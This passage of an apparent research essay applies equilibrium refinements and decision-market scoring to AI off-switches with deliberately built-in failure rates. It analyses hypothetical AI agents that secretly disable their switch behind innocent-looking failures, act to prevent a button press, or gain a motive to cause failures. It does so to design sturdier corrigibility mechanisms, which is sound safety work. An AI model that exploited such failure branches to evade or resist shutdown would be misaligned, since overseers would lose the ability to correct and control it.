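However, the operator may not know she is in the failure branch. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2013) gives Nature moves of probability zero, so a surprised player can blame Nature and doesn't have to conclude that the other player deviated. Dilmé has also shown that letting Nature tremble onto such moves enlarges the set of sequential equilibria. With a built-in failure, this innocent explanation is always available. Suppose the switch fails 1% of the time and the AI secretly disables it 0.01% of the time. An operator who sees the AI carry on with its old objective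 should think there is about a 1% chance of sabotage. If the switch never failed by itself, she could be sure the AI had sabotaged it. A designer who builds in failures should therefore keep a record of them that the AI can't alter.

### Real costs and fixed probabilities

A tremble is mainly a tool of analysis. Selten holds that people do make mistakes and that perfect rationality is a limiting case. Hillas and Kohlberg describe another reading, in which the small probabilities of a tremble represent a player's slight uncertainty about what the others will do. In both readings, the theorist lets these probabilities shrink to zero, so no player loses anything from them in the resulting equilibrium.

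People are worse off when a switch fails, because the AI keeps pursuing an objective they wanted to replace. In the example, a 1% failure rate lowers the operator's expected payoff from 3 to 2.97. If a failure left her with −100 instead of 0, her expected payoff would be 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 100, or 1.97. The AI's incentives would be the same in both cases, since its own payoffs don't change. The designer therefore has to weigh the benefit of a well-defined failure branch against a loss that game theorists don't face.

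On the other hand, trembles make players worry about their own future mistakes, whereas a failing switch doesn't make the AI doubt its own later moves. Hillas and Kohlberg describe a game by Jean-François Mertens in which two people want the same decision and vote on who should make it. In every perfect equilibrium, at least one of them is certain to vote for the other, because one of the two must be at least as likely as the other to blunder when making the decision, and that person does better to hand it over. A player who worried only about the other person's mistakes would vote for themselves. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, note that perfect equilibria of game trees can, more generally, include strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A later refinement, quasi-perfect equilibrium, deals with this by having players allow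 for other people's future mistakes but not their own.

A small fixed probability also differs from one that shrinks to zero. A perfect equilibrium has to be optimal at every step of some sequence of mistake probabilities that shrinks to zero, while a design with a built-in failure has to work at the particular ε the designer chose. If that ε is too large, it can change the result. In the defer-or-resist game, suppose the operator fights by mistake 40% of the time. Resisting is then worth 2 − 3 × 0.4, or 0.8, which is less than 1, so the AI defers. We can't infer from this how it would treat an operator who rarely made mistakes.

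Even a tiny real probability can have the opposite effect to a tremble. Van Damme's example is Selten's chain-store paradox, in which the owner of a chain of shops faces possible competitors in one town after another. Reasoning backwards from the last town implies that the owner should share the trade everywhere, but most people expect the owner to fight early on to frighten off later competitors. Several theorists, among them Kreps and Wilson in a second paper from 1982, explained the early fighting by adding a tiny chance that the owner prefers to fight. While many towns remain, an ordinary owner then imitates one who likes to fight, and competitors stay away.

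The threat to fight collapses under trembles, but a small chance that the owner has different preferences restores it. An operator who dealt with a long series of AIs would be in much the same position as the owner if each AI could see how she had treated the earlier ones. A failed switch also leaves people with an agent whose preferences differ from those they wanted it to have. If others can't tell whether the switch worked, they may have to allow for both objectives in everything the AI does afterwards. Their response could then depend on more than a tremble whose probability goes to zero in the limit.

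### When one player commits first

So far, neither player could commit to a plan in advance. But a designer usually builds the switch, and perhaps publishes a policy on resistance, before the AI makes any decisions. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy, which may include random choices, and a follower then picks a best response. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader's commitment is optimal given how the follower responds. When several responses are equally good for the follower, it picks the one best for the leader in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium and the one worst for the leader in a weak one.

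Committing to a plan doesn't ensure that the plan is sensible in situations that aren't expected to arise. *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment* (Farina, Marchesi and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the leader can take a payoff of 5 or let the follower move. The follower's best move gives the leader 10. If the follower makes a mistake, the leader has to choose between 0 and 1. A commitment to choose 0 is still part of a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the follower isn't expected to make the mistake. A leader who allowed for mistakes would choose 1 and still get 10 if the follower made none.

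Farina and colleagues therefore add trembles for both players. At each level of mistakes, the leader can commit only to strategies that give every move at least its minimum probability, and the follower must choose a best response under the same kind of restriction. They find the Stackelberg equilibria at each level and then let the minimum probabilities go to zero. Players allow for their own future mistakes as well as each other's in one scheme, and only for the other player's in the second.

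A limit of strong Stackelberg equilibria need not be a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In another of their examples, the follower can take a safe option that gives each player 1, or let the leader choose between two outcomes. One gives the leader 10 and the follower 1, and the other gives both of them 0. The leader commits to the first outcome. The follower gets 1 either way, so in the strong version it breaks the tie in the leader's favor and the leader gets 10. But if the leader chooses the wrong outcome 1% of the time, the follower expects only 0.99 from leaving the choice to the leader, so it takes the safe option and the leader gets 1. The same happens with any positive chance of a mistake, so the leader still gets 1 in the limit, although the original game has a strong equilibrium that gives it 10.

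The weak version has a similar problem, but Farina and colleagues prove that it disappears if one considers all Stackelberg equilibria together, whatever the rule for breaking ties. Every sequence of these equilibria has at least one limit as the mistakes vanish, and every such limit is a Stackelberg equilibrium of the original game.

This result about ties is relevant to Armstrong's design, which deliberately makes the agent indifferent. If a press and no press are worth the same under u and interfering with the button loses the agent no utility, the agent is tied between interfering and leaving the button alone. A designer who assumes that it will leave the button alone is assuming that the tie will break in people's favor, but the smallest change in the agent's expectations could make it interfere instead. A small bonus for accepting the change, as in Hudson's method, would give some protection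 if it were larger than any utility the agent could lose through the mistakes.

Commitment also changes the game between the AI and its operator. If she can bind herself to fight, the threat is no longer empty. The AI defers and she gets 3. In fact, she gets 3 from any commitment to fight with a probability q of at least one third, assuming that the AI defers when it is tied. Now suppose that the AI resists by mistake 1% of the time. Committing to fight every time gives her 2.96, as before. Committing to fight one time in three gives her

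0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × (1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 1) ≈ 2.973.

So she keeps the threat but makes it as mild as she can without losing the AI's deference. In practice, she might set q a little above one third to avoid relying on a tie. With a switch that fails 1% of the time and no trembles, every q from one third up to 1 gives her the same 2.97, which gives her no reason to prefer a mild threat to a severe one.

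## Choosing which failures can happen and their relative odds

Giving failure a small probability determines what an agent should believe after a failure only if the failure has one possible cause. With two possible causes, the belief depends on their relative odds, which can stay the same however rare both become. A designer who specifies only a tiny probability of failure therefore hasn't determined what the agent will do.

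Suppose an agent runs a machine that processes goods in batches, and u counts the batches it saves. The agent finds that somebody has pressed the button but its objective is still u. The operator may have pressed it and the wire lost the signal, which happens with probability ε. Or an intruder may have pressed it and the switch rejected the press for lack of a code, which happens with probability kε, where k > 0. Saving the current batch adds 1 to u, and losing it adds 0. If the operator pressed the button, she is on her way to open the machine, and the agent can save the batch only by waiting for her. If an intruder pressed it, nobody is coming, and the agent can save the batch only by carrying on.

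The agent's belief that the wire lost the signal is

ε / (ε + kε) = 1/(1 + k).

| k | Belief in a lost signal | Expected payoff from waiting | Expected payoff from carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The agent waits if k is below 1 and carries on if k is above 1. Because ε cancels, the table is the same whether failures happen once in a hundred presses or once in a billion. As with the bakery owner's belief about the newcomer's oven, taking a limit doesn't determine the agent's belief, because each k gives a different limit. If rejected presses have probability ε² instead of kε, the belief in a lost signal is 1/(1 + ε), which approaches certainty as ε shrinks. If k keeps alternating between 1/3 and 3 as ε shrinks, there is no limit. Full support, which means giving every possible event a positive probability, guarantees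 that the agent has a belief but doesn't determine which one.

The ratio k also affects what the agent does before anybody presses, because the compensation term contains the value of u in the failure branch. This is true even if the term counts only lost signals, which a designer might reasonably want because nobody meant an intruder's press to change the objective. The agent waits after every failed press when k is below 1, so a lost signal is worth 1, but it carries on when k is above 1, so a lost signal is worth 0. The compensation therefore drops by 1 as k rises past 1. If the agent expects 1 when nobody presses, it loses nothing from the operator's press when k is below 1, but would make some effort to prevent the press when k is above 1.

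### Assuming that costly mistakes are rarer

Game theorists have the same difficulty with trembles, the small mistakes players might make. Selten's perfect equilibrium needs only one sequence of vanishing trembles that supports the equilibrium, and Kim (2014), in *Refinements of Perfect Equilibria*, objects that this ignores every sequence that counts against it.

One response is to allow only plausible series. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, assumes that players make worse mistakes much less often. A set of strategies in which every player gives every option a positive probability is δ-proper if, whenever option a would earn a player less than option b, the player chooses a at most δ times as often as b. A proper equilibrium is a limit of δ-proper sets as δ goes to zero. Myerson shows that proper equilibria always exist and are always perfect, but some perfect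 equilibria are not proper.

Suppose a console has a pause button and a reset button. The operator gets 3 if she presses neither, 2 if she presses pause and 0 if she presses reset, so she never presses either on purpose. The agent can tell that she pressed a button, but not which one. It gets 1 if it prepares for the button she pressed and 0 if it prepares for the other. It should therefore prepare for whichever button she presses by accident more often. Either could be the more common accident, so both plans belong to perfect equilibria.

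But she loses 3 by hitting reset and only 1 by hitting pause. In a δ-proper set of strategies, she hits reset at most δ times as often as pause, so the agent assigns a pause a probability of at least 1/(1 + δ). This probability is about 99% at δ = 0.01 and approaches 100% as δ shrinks to 0. Preparing for a pause is therefore the agent's only choice that belongs to a proper equilibrium.

Assuming that worse mistakes are less likely makes sense if people take more care when more is at stake. It makes less sense if a serious mistake is easy to make, such as bumping a large reset button next to the door. *Extended Proper Equilibrium* also compares mistakes by different players, so that everyone regards any mistake that doesn't reduce a player's payoff in equilibrium as likelier than any that does. With at least three players, this could help an agent decide whether an operator or a technician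 was more likely to have slipped. It can't rank a worn wire against a faulty lock, because neither has a payoff. For those failures, a designer needs failure data or a device with known odds.

### Surviving every tremble

*On stability of perfect equilibrium points* (Okada, 1981) avoids the question of which trembles are plausible by requiring stability against all of them. A tremble can be a minimum probability for each option. An equilibrium is strictly perfect if, for every sequence of minimum probabilities that shrinks to zero, the perturbed games have equilibria that converge to it.

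However, such an equilibrium may not exist, and the console game has none. Each slip leaves the operator worse off, so she makes it only as often as its minimum probability requires. The equilibria of the perturbed games converge on preparing for a pause if the minimum for pause is always twice the minimum for reset, but on preparing for a reset if it is always half. No single equilibrium is therefore the limit in both cases.

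A compromise action can be the best choice over a range of ratios. Kim discusses a game in which one player scores 3 by guessing correctly which of two rare mistakes the other made, 0 by guessing wrongly, and 2 by choosing a hedge that works either way. Similarly, suppose that slowing the machine down saves two thirds of the batch whoever pressed the button. Slowing down then saves more on average than waiting when 1/(1 + k) is below 2/3, or k is above 1/2, and more than carrying on when k is below 2. The agent should therefore slow the machine when k is between 1/2 and 2, and commit to one explanation outside that range.

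In the game that Kim discusses, the hedge is part of a strictly perfect equilibrium even though it isn't the best response at every ratio. This is possible because a player can make a mistake more often than its minimum probability requires. If one mistake has a much higher minimum than the other, the first player can deliberately make the rarer one more often until the hedge is worth choosing again. With suitable mistakes by the second player, this doesn't lower the first player's payoff.

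Wires and locks don't offset each other's failures like this. The more relevant test for a switch is Elon Kohlberg's truly perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy must be a best response to every sequence of trembles that converges on the equilibrium. The hedge fails this test. Kim proves that every truly perfect equilibrium is both strictly perfect and proper. True perfection is therefore a stronger requirement than either, and it too may have no solution.

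Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, look for a set of equilibria instead of a single one. Roughly, a stable set is a minimal closed set of equilibria such that every game with small enough trembles has an equilibrium close to some member of the set. In the console game, the stable set has two members. In both, the operator touches neither button, but the agent prepares for a pause in one and a reset in the other. Whatever the ratio of her slips, if they are rare enough, the game with those slips has an equilibrium close to at least one of the two.

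Kohlberg and Mertens list three conditions that seem necessary for stability. Backwards induction requires sensible play at later points in the game, iterated dominance requires a solution to survive the repeated removal of inferior strategies, and invariance requires that the solution not depend on inessential details of how one draws the game tree. Their work led to several competing definitions, and *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Hillas, 1990) proposed another to meet all of their requirements.

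A stable set is often enough to predict what players will do. Under both members of the console's stable set, the operator leaves the console alone. But the designer of a switch needs to know what the agent would do after a failure, and this differs between the two members.

### Small doubts about payoffs

A surprising move may be a slip, or the player may have had payoffs that nobody expected. *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine, 1988) examines which equilibria an analyst can still reject when slightly unsure of the payoffs.

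They call an equilibrium strict if each player would do worse with any other strategy, apart from strategies that always lead to the same results. An equilibrium is near strict if it is the limit of strict equilibria in games that get closer to the original. In the broadest form of this definition, a nearby game begins with a chance event that picks one of several versions of the original. The moves are the same in every version, but the payoffs may differ, and some players may know more than others about which version they are in. As the games get closer, the probability of a version with almost exactly the original payoffs approaches 1. The payoffs in the other versions stay within fixed bounds, so a very unlikely version can't matter by having enormous payoffs.

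Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, under this notion of closeness, a set of non-random strategies is near strict if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium. An analyst who allows for all such doubts therefore can't reject any Nash equilibrium in non-random strategies, even one that rests on an empty threat.

The defer-or-resist game shows how this can happen. Trembles ruled out the equilibrium in which the AI defers because the operator plans to fight, since once the AI resists, she gets −1 from fighting and 1 from yielding. We can add a second version of the game, which occurs with probability η, where the AI gets 2 from resisting whatever the operator does, and she gets 2 from fighting but only 1 from yielding. Only the AI knows which version they are playing.

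There is now an equilibrium in which the AI defers in the original version and resists in the new one. When the operator sees resistance, she concludes that she is in the new version, so she fights. In the original version, the AI therefore defers, because it gets 1 by deferring and would get −1 by resisting. For any η above zero, each of them would do worse by acting differently, so the operator's threat to fight, which was not credible under trembles, is credible again.

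What happens if both kinds of surprise are possible? Suppose the AI also resists by mistake with probability δ in the original version. The cases in which it resists contribute 2η − δ(1 − η) to the operator's expected payoff if she fights and η + δ(1 − η) if she yields. Fighting is better when

η > 2δ(1 − η),

so roughly when the new version is more than twice as likely as a slip. If η is 1% and δ is 0.1%, she fights. If the two figures are the other way round, she yields. Both can be as small as one likes, and their ratio still decides what she does.

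The AI in this example knows more about the operator's payoffs than she does. Fudenberg and colleagues accept that this may be too generous, so they also consider doubts under which each player has private information only about their own payoffs, independent of everybody else's. The operator would then know that yielding pays her more, and her threat would again not be credible. But other equilibria that aren't subgame perfect survive even under these narrower doubts. An equilibrium survives if each player's strategy is the strictly best response to some series of trembles over whole plans. A player who sees an unexpected move can then conclude that the opponent has unusual payoffs and will probably make more unexpected moves.

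A third version allows the players' types to be related, perhaps because the players had the same teacher. The corresponding trembles are then correlated across players. In one example, a player facing two opponents who act independently can guarantee at least 0 by randomizing between two moves. If the opponents' deviations come in matched pairs, neither move is worth more than −0.5.

Equipment failures can be correlated too. Suppose the wire loses 1% of signals and the log misses 1% of presses. If the faults are independent, an agent that notices a lost signal should think there is a 1% chance that the log missed the press. If both faults come only from a shared power supply, the agent should be certain that the log missed the press. A list of separate failure rates doesn't distinguish these cases, so a designer has to specify how often failures happen together.

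### Error rates that vary with the situation

Another group of models uses small random changes to predict what a population will do in the long run. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) consider a population in which people tend to move to whichever strategy is currently more successful, but occasionally change at random. They find that these random changes, which they call mutations, drastically reduce the set of equilibria. Their mutation rate is the same in every state of the population, whereas Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, let it vary between states.

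In their example, everyone plays this game with everyone else. Two people who both choose strategy 1 get 8 each, and two who both choose strategy 2 get 6 each. If they choose differently, the one with strategy 1 gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each period, everyone picks the best reply to what the others did in the previous period.

Strategy 2 is the better reply if more than 40% of the others choose it. Without mutations, a large population therefore normally settles permanently with everyone on strategy 1 or everyone on strategy 2. In a population of 100, it takes about 40 simultaneous mutations to switch everyone from strategy 1 to strategy 2, and about 60 to switch them back. If each person mutates with probability ε, these events have probabilities on the order of ε⁴⁰ and ε⁶⁰. The second is far rarer, so as ε shrinks, the population spends almost all its time on strategy 2, even though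 everyone would be better off on strategy 1.

Bergin and Lipman doubt that people would experiment as much when they are already earning 8, the highest payoff in the game. Suppose the mutation rate is εᵃ when few people choose strategy 2 and ε otherwise. At a = 2, the chance of dislodging strategy 1 is on the order of ε⁸⁰, which is smaller than the ε⁶⁰ chance of dislodging strategy 2, so the population spends almost all its time on strategy 1. In a large population, the prediction reverses when a passes about 3/2.

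Their theorem covers any process of this kind with finitely many states. For any steady distribution over states that the process could have without mutations, and any model of how mutations affect it, there are arbitrarily small mutation rates that bring its long-run behavior arbitrarily close to that distribution. This holds under mild conditions: the process must approach the original one smoothly as the rates go to zero, positive rates must eventually let it get from any state to any other, and the chance of leaving a state must depend only on that state's own rate. So mutations by themselves don't rule out any of the original long-run predictions. Ruling any out requires an assumption about how the rates vary.

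This theorem depends on letting the rates shrink at different speeds. Bergin and Lipman note that in the standard models, rates that differ only by constant factors select the same states in the limit as equal rates do. For example, if people on strategy 1 mutate a thousandth as often as people on strategy 2, the comparison is between (ε/1000)⁴⁰ and ε⁶⁰, and the first is still larger once ε is below one in a million.

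The constant k decided everything in the batch example because a lost signal and a rejected press take one rare event each. In the population example, dislodging strategy 1 takes 40 mutations and dislodging strategy 2 takes 60, so a small enough ε makes the 20 extra mutations outweigh any constant. But a switch with a real failure chance never reaches the limit where ε goes to zero. If ε is 1% in the population example, the factor of a thousand still keeps people on strategy 1.

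van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, answer Bergin and Lipman with a model of where mistakes come from. People weigh the losses from mistakes against the cost of controlling their actions. In the example, a mistake costs 6 when everyone else is on strategy 2 but only 4 when everyone else is on strategy 1, so people would take more care on strategy 2. According to *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005), the model does imply lower mutation rates in the equilibrium that equal rates would select, though it attributes this to players' attention to losses and not to control costs. I.e., the original prediction can be defended, but the defense needs an account of why people make mistakes, which is what Bergin and Lipman had asked for.

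### Fixing the odds or doing without them

A designer can supply that account by building the source of the failures. Selten's formula for trembles has separate terms for the chance of a lapse and for the action chosen during one. A switch could likewise make two random draws. The first makes the switch fail with probability ε, and the second picks the kind of failure using fixed odds. Lowering ε makes every kind of failure rarer without changing their relative odds. If the designer publishes those odds, the agent, the operator and any auditor can all calculate the same beliefs.

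This works only for failures that the designer controls. In the batch example, the designer can use a random device to set how often the wire drops the signal, but can't set how often intruders appear. Suppose the wire has a 1% chance of dropping a signal and the chance of a rejected intruder is 0.5%. Then k is 0.5 and the agent waits. If the designer cuts the first figure to 0.1% to make the switch more reliable, k rises to 5 and the agent carries on. The designer has then unintentionally changed how the agent behaves after a failure. A designer therefore has to publish the ratios as well as the total, and recalculate them whenever either rate changes. The figures also have to stay accurate while the agent is acting, and they may not if the agent can change the odds itself.

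It helps to stay well away from the ratio at which the best action changes. If the designer estimates k at 0.9, a true value just 12% higher would make the agent do the opposite of what the designer expected. If the estimate is 0.1, the true value could be nine times as high and the agent would still wait.

The alternative is to require behavior that is optimal at every ratio k, as in a truly perfect equilibrium. For a single decision, an action meets this requirement exactly when it is best, or tied for best, in each case taken separately. This is necessary because k can be small enough that only the lost signal matters or large enough that only the rejected press does. It is sufficient because the action's expected payoff at any k is a weighted average of its payoffs in the two cases. Waiting is not best after a rejected press, carrying on is not best after a lost signal, and slowing down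 is not best in either case, so none of the three meets the requirement.

A designer who wants to meet this requirement will usually have to change the situation. If batches could survive a pause, waiting would score 1 no matter who had pressed the button, and k wouldn't matter. A weaker version requires only an action that is optimal over a range of ratios. Slowing down qualifies if the designer is confident that k lies between 1/2 and 2.

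The best solution for this machine is probably to let the agent tell the two cases apart. If the switch keeps a record of rejected presses that the agent can read, the single information set becomes two. The agent waits after a lost signal and carries on after a rejected press, so it gets 1 either way, and the value of the failure branch no longer depends on k. Even if the record is wrong 1% of the time in each case, the agent should still trust it for any k between 1/99 and 99, so the designer needs only a rough idea of how common intruders are.

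## Choosing how small the chance can be

After setting the relative odds of different failures, a designer must choose their total probability, ε. It should be low, because the AI ignores the button press whenever a failure occurs. With Armstrong's formula, ε can be as low as the designer likes if the AI is an exact optimizer, because ε cancels. But real agents plan imperfectly and may neglect a branch that they expect only once in a million presses. The quality of the agent's planning therefore sets a lower bound on ε, and the harm from ignored presses sets an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, no value of ε is acceptable.

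### Where the answer stops changing

Even an exact optimizer can act differently at different values of ε. The agent that couldn't tell whether its switch had worked carried on after a press when ε was above 0.3 and shut down when ε was below that. But its behavior changed only at 0.3, so it shuts down at ε = one in a trillion just as it does at ε = 0.2.

Every finite two-player game with perfect recall has a threshold of this kind. In *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) study games in which each player must give any sequence of k moves a probability of at least εᵏ. They show that a single formula gives an equilibrium for every positive ε up to some number δ. In this formula, the probability of each move is one polynomial in ε divided by another. The probability may change slightly as ε shrinks, but it approaches a limit that one can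 compute from the coefficients. Together, the limits form a quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players ignore their own future mistakes.

The reason is easiest to see in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Finding an equilibrium then means solving a linear program, which is the problem of maximizing a linear expression under linear constraints. If there is a solution, one lies at a corner of the region the constraints allow, and whether a given corner is optimal depends on the signs of finitely many polynomials in ε. For small positive ε, a polynomial has the same sign as the coefficient of its lowest-order term. For example, ε − 50ε² is positive for every ε between 0 and 0.02, because the second term is smaller than the first there. Once ε is so small that reducing it further changes none of the signs, the same corner stays optimal for all smaller positive ε.

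Miltersen and Sørensen also calculate a value that is certain to be small enough. For a linear program with n equations and no coefficient larger than V, it is

ε* = ½ × n^(−n−1) × V^(−2n−1).

With ten equations and coefficients of up to 10, this is 5 × 10⁻³³. They concede that such a value is "quite impractical", since the computer has to handle numbers with very many digits.

Farina, Gatti and Sandholm show in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* (2018) that such formulas can give a much smaller ε than necessary. For a simplified poker game with 5,500 possible endings, the formula gives an ε of around 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³. Their solver's ordinary arithmetic became unreliable once ε fell below 1/500. So they start with an ε of 1/10, solve the game, and check whether the solution stays optimal for all smaller values. If it doesn't, they halve ε and try again.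 In the poker game they could stop at 1/2,560, which took about 7 seconds, whereas the older method took almost 28 minutes. The smallest ε needed in any of their ten test games was 1/327,680.

The designer of a switch can use the same check by computing the agent's plan at the proposed ε and testing whether that plan is still optimal at every smaller value. If it is, the agent will behave the same way even if the switch turns out to be more reliable than expected.

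These fast methods work only for two-player zero-sum games, as does a learning method in *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) that converges to a perfect equilibrium. But an AI and its operator usually share some interests. For other two-player games, Miltersen and Sørensen give an algorithm that treats ε as a symbol rather than a number, but they don't guarantee that it is fast. For three or more players, *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014) deals only with approximating a perfect equilibrium.

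### Agents that plan imperfectly

Suppose an agent's whole plan is worth at most η less than the best possible plan. In a branch with probability p, let d be the amount it loses by not acting as well as it could. By the earlier argument about trembles, correcting the plan for this branch would raise the total by p × d. But the old plan was within η of the best, so the total can't rise by more than η. Therefore p × d ≤ η, or

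d ≤ η/p.

With η = 0.001 and p = 0.0001, the agent can lose up to η/p = 10 in the branch. In the running example, u is worth exactly 10 after a failed press, so the agent could lose all of it and still be within 0.001 of a perfect total. No tighter bound is possible in general, because a plan that loses η/p in this branch and is perfect elsewhere falls short by exactly η.

This neglect can undo the compensation. Suppose the designers estimate C from what the agent achieves after failed presses. With a competent agent, they get C = 6, as before. If the agent neglects the branch and gets 0, they set C = 0 − 4 = −4, and a successful switch is worth 4 − 4 = 0 to the agent. It expects 10 if nobody presses, so it has a strong reason to prevent the press.

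The bound treats C as a fixed number while the agent plans for the failure branch. If the design instead recalculated C from the agent's plan, a foolish plan for failures would also reduce the payoff from successful switches. The agent would then lose the full 10 after every press, so it would have a strong reason to plan carefully.

The relevant p is the probability of the failure branch when the agent makes its plan. If the agent assigns probability r to anybody pressing the button, p is r × ε. At r = 2%, ε has to be fifty times as large to limit the loss as tightly as it would if a press were certain. But an agent that replans after discovering the failure has p = 1, and it can lose no more than η. So the bound mainly concerns agents that fix their plans in advance, or that learned their habits in training where failures were rare.

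A branch that depends on several rare events is even harder to handle. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) shows that if every move has a probability of at least ε, play reaches every information set with probability at least ε^H, where H is the height of the game tree. With ε = 0.01 and three moves, the guaranteed probability is only one in a million. An agent with η = 0.001 could lose up to 0.001 / 0.000001 = 1,000 at such a point.

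Game theorists call a set of strategies an approximate equilibrium if no player could gain more than some small amount by changing only their own. This amount, usually written ε, is a tolerance like η, not a probability. Because the definition covers only a player's total expected payoff, it allows foolish plans for unlikely situations. In the defer-or-resist game, if the AI resists by mistake with probability δ, planning to fight lowers the operator's expected payoff by 2δ, which is 0.002 when δ = 0.1%. With a tolerance of 0.002 or more, her empty threat is part of an approximate equilibrium, even though the same tremble rules it out for exact optimizers.

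A stricter definition requires each player's strategy to be within the tolerance of the best available payoff at every information set, given that play has reached it. Once the AI has resisted, fighting leaves the operator worse off by 2, so this definition rules out her threat to fight at any tolerance below 2. A designer can hold an agent to this standard by testing it in the failure branch.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody may check

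Another way to make an agent attend to a branch with small probability p is to multiply its payoffs there by 1/p. A loss of d in that branch then lowers the expected total by p × d/p = d. Researchers who study how to pay forecasters arrived at the same weighting because they also need sensible answers about events that usually don't happen.

In a decision market, experts forecast the result of each option, and a decision maker reads the forecasts before picking one. Nobody learns how the other options would have turned out. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's current forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit from solar and a 2/5 chance from wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company will pick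 whichever option looks more likely to be profitable, and it scores the expert on how much they improve the forecast for that option.

If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing for correcting the solar forecast. But if the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company picks solar, and the expert can expect a score of 2/9 for that correction. Nobody will ever check the claim about wind, because the company didn't pick it. Othman and Sandholm pointed out this problem in 2010.

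*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), by the same four researchers, proves that a payment rule can make honesty strictly the best policy if and only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen. A positive probability is necessary because two experts might disagree only about an option that the company will never pick. Any given report would then earn both of them the same expected payment, so no rule could make each of them strictly prefer their own honest report to the other's.

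To show that it is sufficient, Chen and colleagues divide each score by the probability of the option that the company picked. Suppose the company picks wind 99% of the time and solar 1% of the time. The expert's correction to solar then adds 100 times as much to the score in 1% of cases, so it still adds 2/9 on average. The expert gets this without lying. Claiming that wind has no chance would lower the expert's score by an average of 0.32, whatever the probabilities. The option's probability cancels, just as ε does in Armstrong's formula.

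The drawback of the weighting is that smaller probabilities lead to larger gains and losses. In the example, the expert gains or loses 2/3 of a point on solar before weighting, depending on whether solar makes a profit. At a probability of 1% this becomes about 67 points, and at one in a million about 667,000. Chen and colleagues prove that the decision maker's worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability of any option approaches zero.

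The minimum probability for each option is therefore the largest unweighted payment divided by the budget. With a budget of 10 points, the company would have to pick solar at least 1/15 of the time and could pick wind the rest of the time. If the budget were 1 point and both forecasts might earn 2/3 of a point, each option would need a probability of at least 2/3. These add up to more than 1, so no way of choosing would fit the budget.

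*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that small probabilities make the payments highly variable. An agent with weighted payoffs would have the same problem. If the failure branch is worth 10 and has a probability of 0.0001, the agent gets 100,000 from it about once in 10,000 presses and nothing the rest of the time. The average is 10, but the standard deviation is about 1,000. An agent that learned this average from experience would need around a million presses to estimate it with a standard error of 1. Fixed weights would also give the agent a motive to cause failures, since doubling their probability would double the average to 20.

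Chen and colleagues offer an alternative that doesn't need random choices. The decision maker asks a single expert to recommend an option, and pays the expert so that recommending the decision maker's best option is also best for the expert. This works for decisions but not for a compensation term, which requires the value of the failure branch and not just the best action. Their survey of related work includes a design closer to Armstrong's. Boutilier (2012) considers an expert with a personal stake in the decision, and compensates them for any loss so that they are indifferent to which option the decision maker picks.

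### The harm from ignored presses

People can also set a limit on failures from their own side. If each press fails independently with probability ε, the chance of at least one failure in n presses is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 1,000 independent presses at ε = 0.0001, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5%. The count should include presses on every copy of the agent, so a design that looks safe for one machine may not be safe for a large fleet. If a single random draw decided the result for all 1,000 presses, the chance of any failure would fall to 0.01%, but all 1,000 would then fail together. The expected number of failures is 0.1 in both cases. A single draw is better if even one ignored press would be a disaster, while separate draws are better if people can cope with a few ignored presses as long as they don't come at once.

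The table compares this risk with the most an agent could lose in the failure branch if its plan is within 0.001 of the best and it is certain that somebody will press the button.

| ε | Possible loss in the failure branch | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 presses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 99.996% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 9.5% |
| 0.00001 | 100 | 1.0% |

Let D be the largest loss in the failure branch that the designer can accept, and let a be the largest acceptable chance of at least one failure. The two requirements are then

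η/(r × D) ≤ ε ≤ 1 − (1 − a)^(1/n).

When a is small, the right-hand side is close to a/n, so a suitable ε exists only if η is at most about r × D × a/n.

Suppose the designer accepts a loss of 1 in the failure branch and a 1% chance of any failure in 1,000 presses, and a press is certain. Then ε can be at most about 0.00001. If the agent plans to within η = 0.000001, any ε between 0.000001 and 0.00001 will work. But if η = 0.001, ε must be at least 0.001, which is about a hundred times the upper limit, so no value works.

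The designer then has to change something else. The agent could plan a hundred times more accurately, or people could limit themselves to 10 presses. People could also accept a 63% chance of a failure, but few would. Accepting a loss of 100 in the failure branch would satisfy the inequality, but only 10 is at stake there, so the agent could ignore the branch entirely.

The inequality also leaves out how many presses it takes to check the failure rate. At ε = 0.00001, a designer who wanted to observe 30 real failures would have to wait for about 3 million presses.

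### When others can't see the commitment clearly

A designer who builds in failures is making a commitment, because the failures do harm and serve only to change how the agent plans. Such commitments have a problem that economists know from markets where one firm moves first. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other player observes the move with even slight noise.

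In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) use a game much like Bagwell's example. A leader plays S or C, and then a follower plays S or C. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
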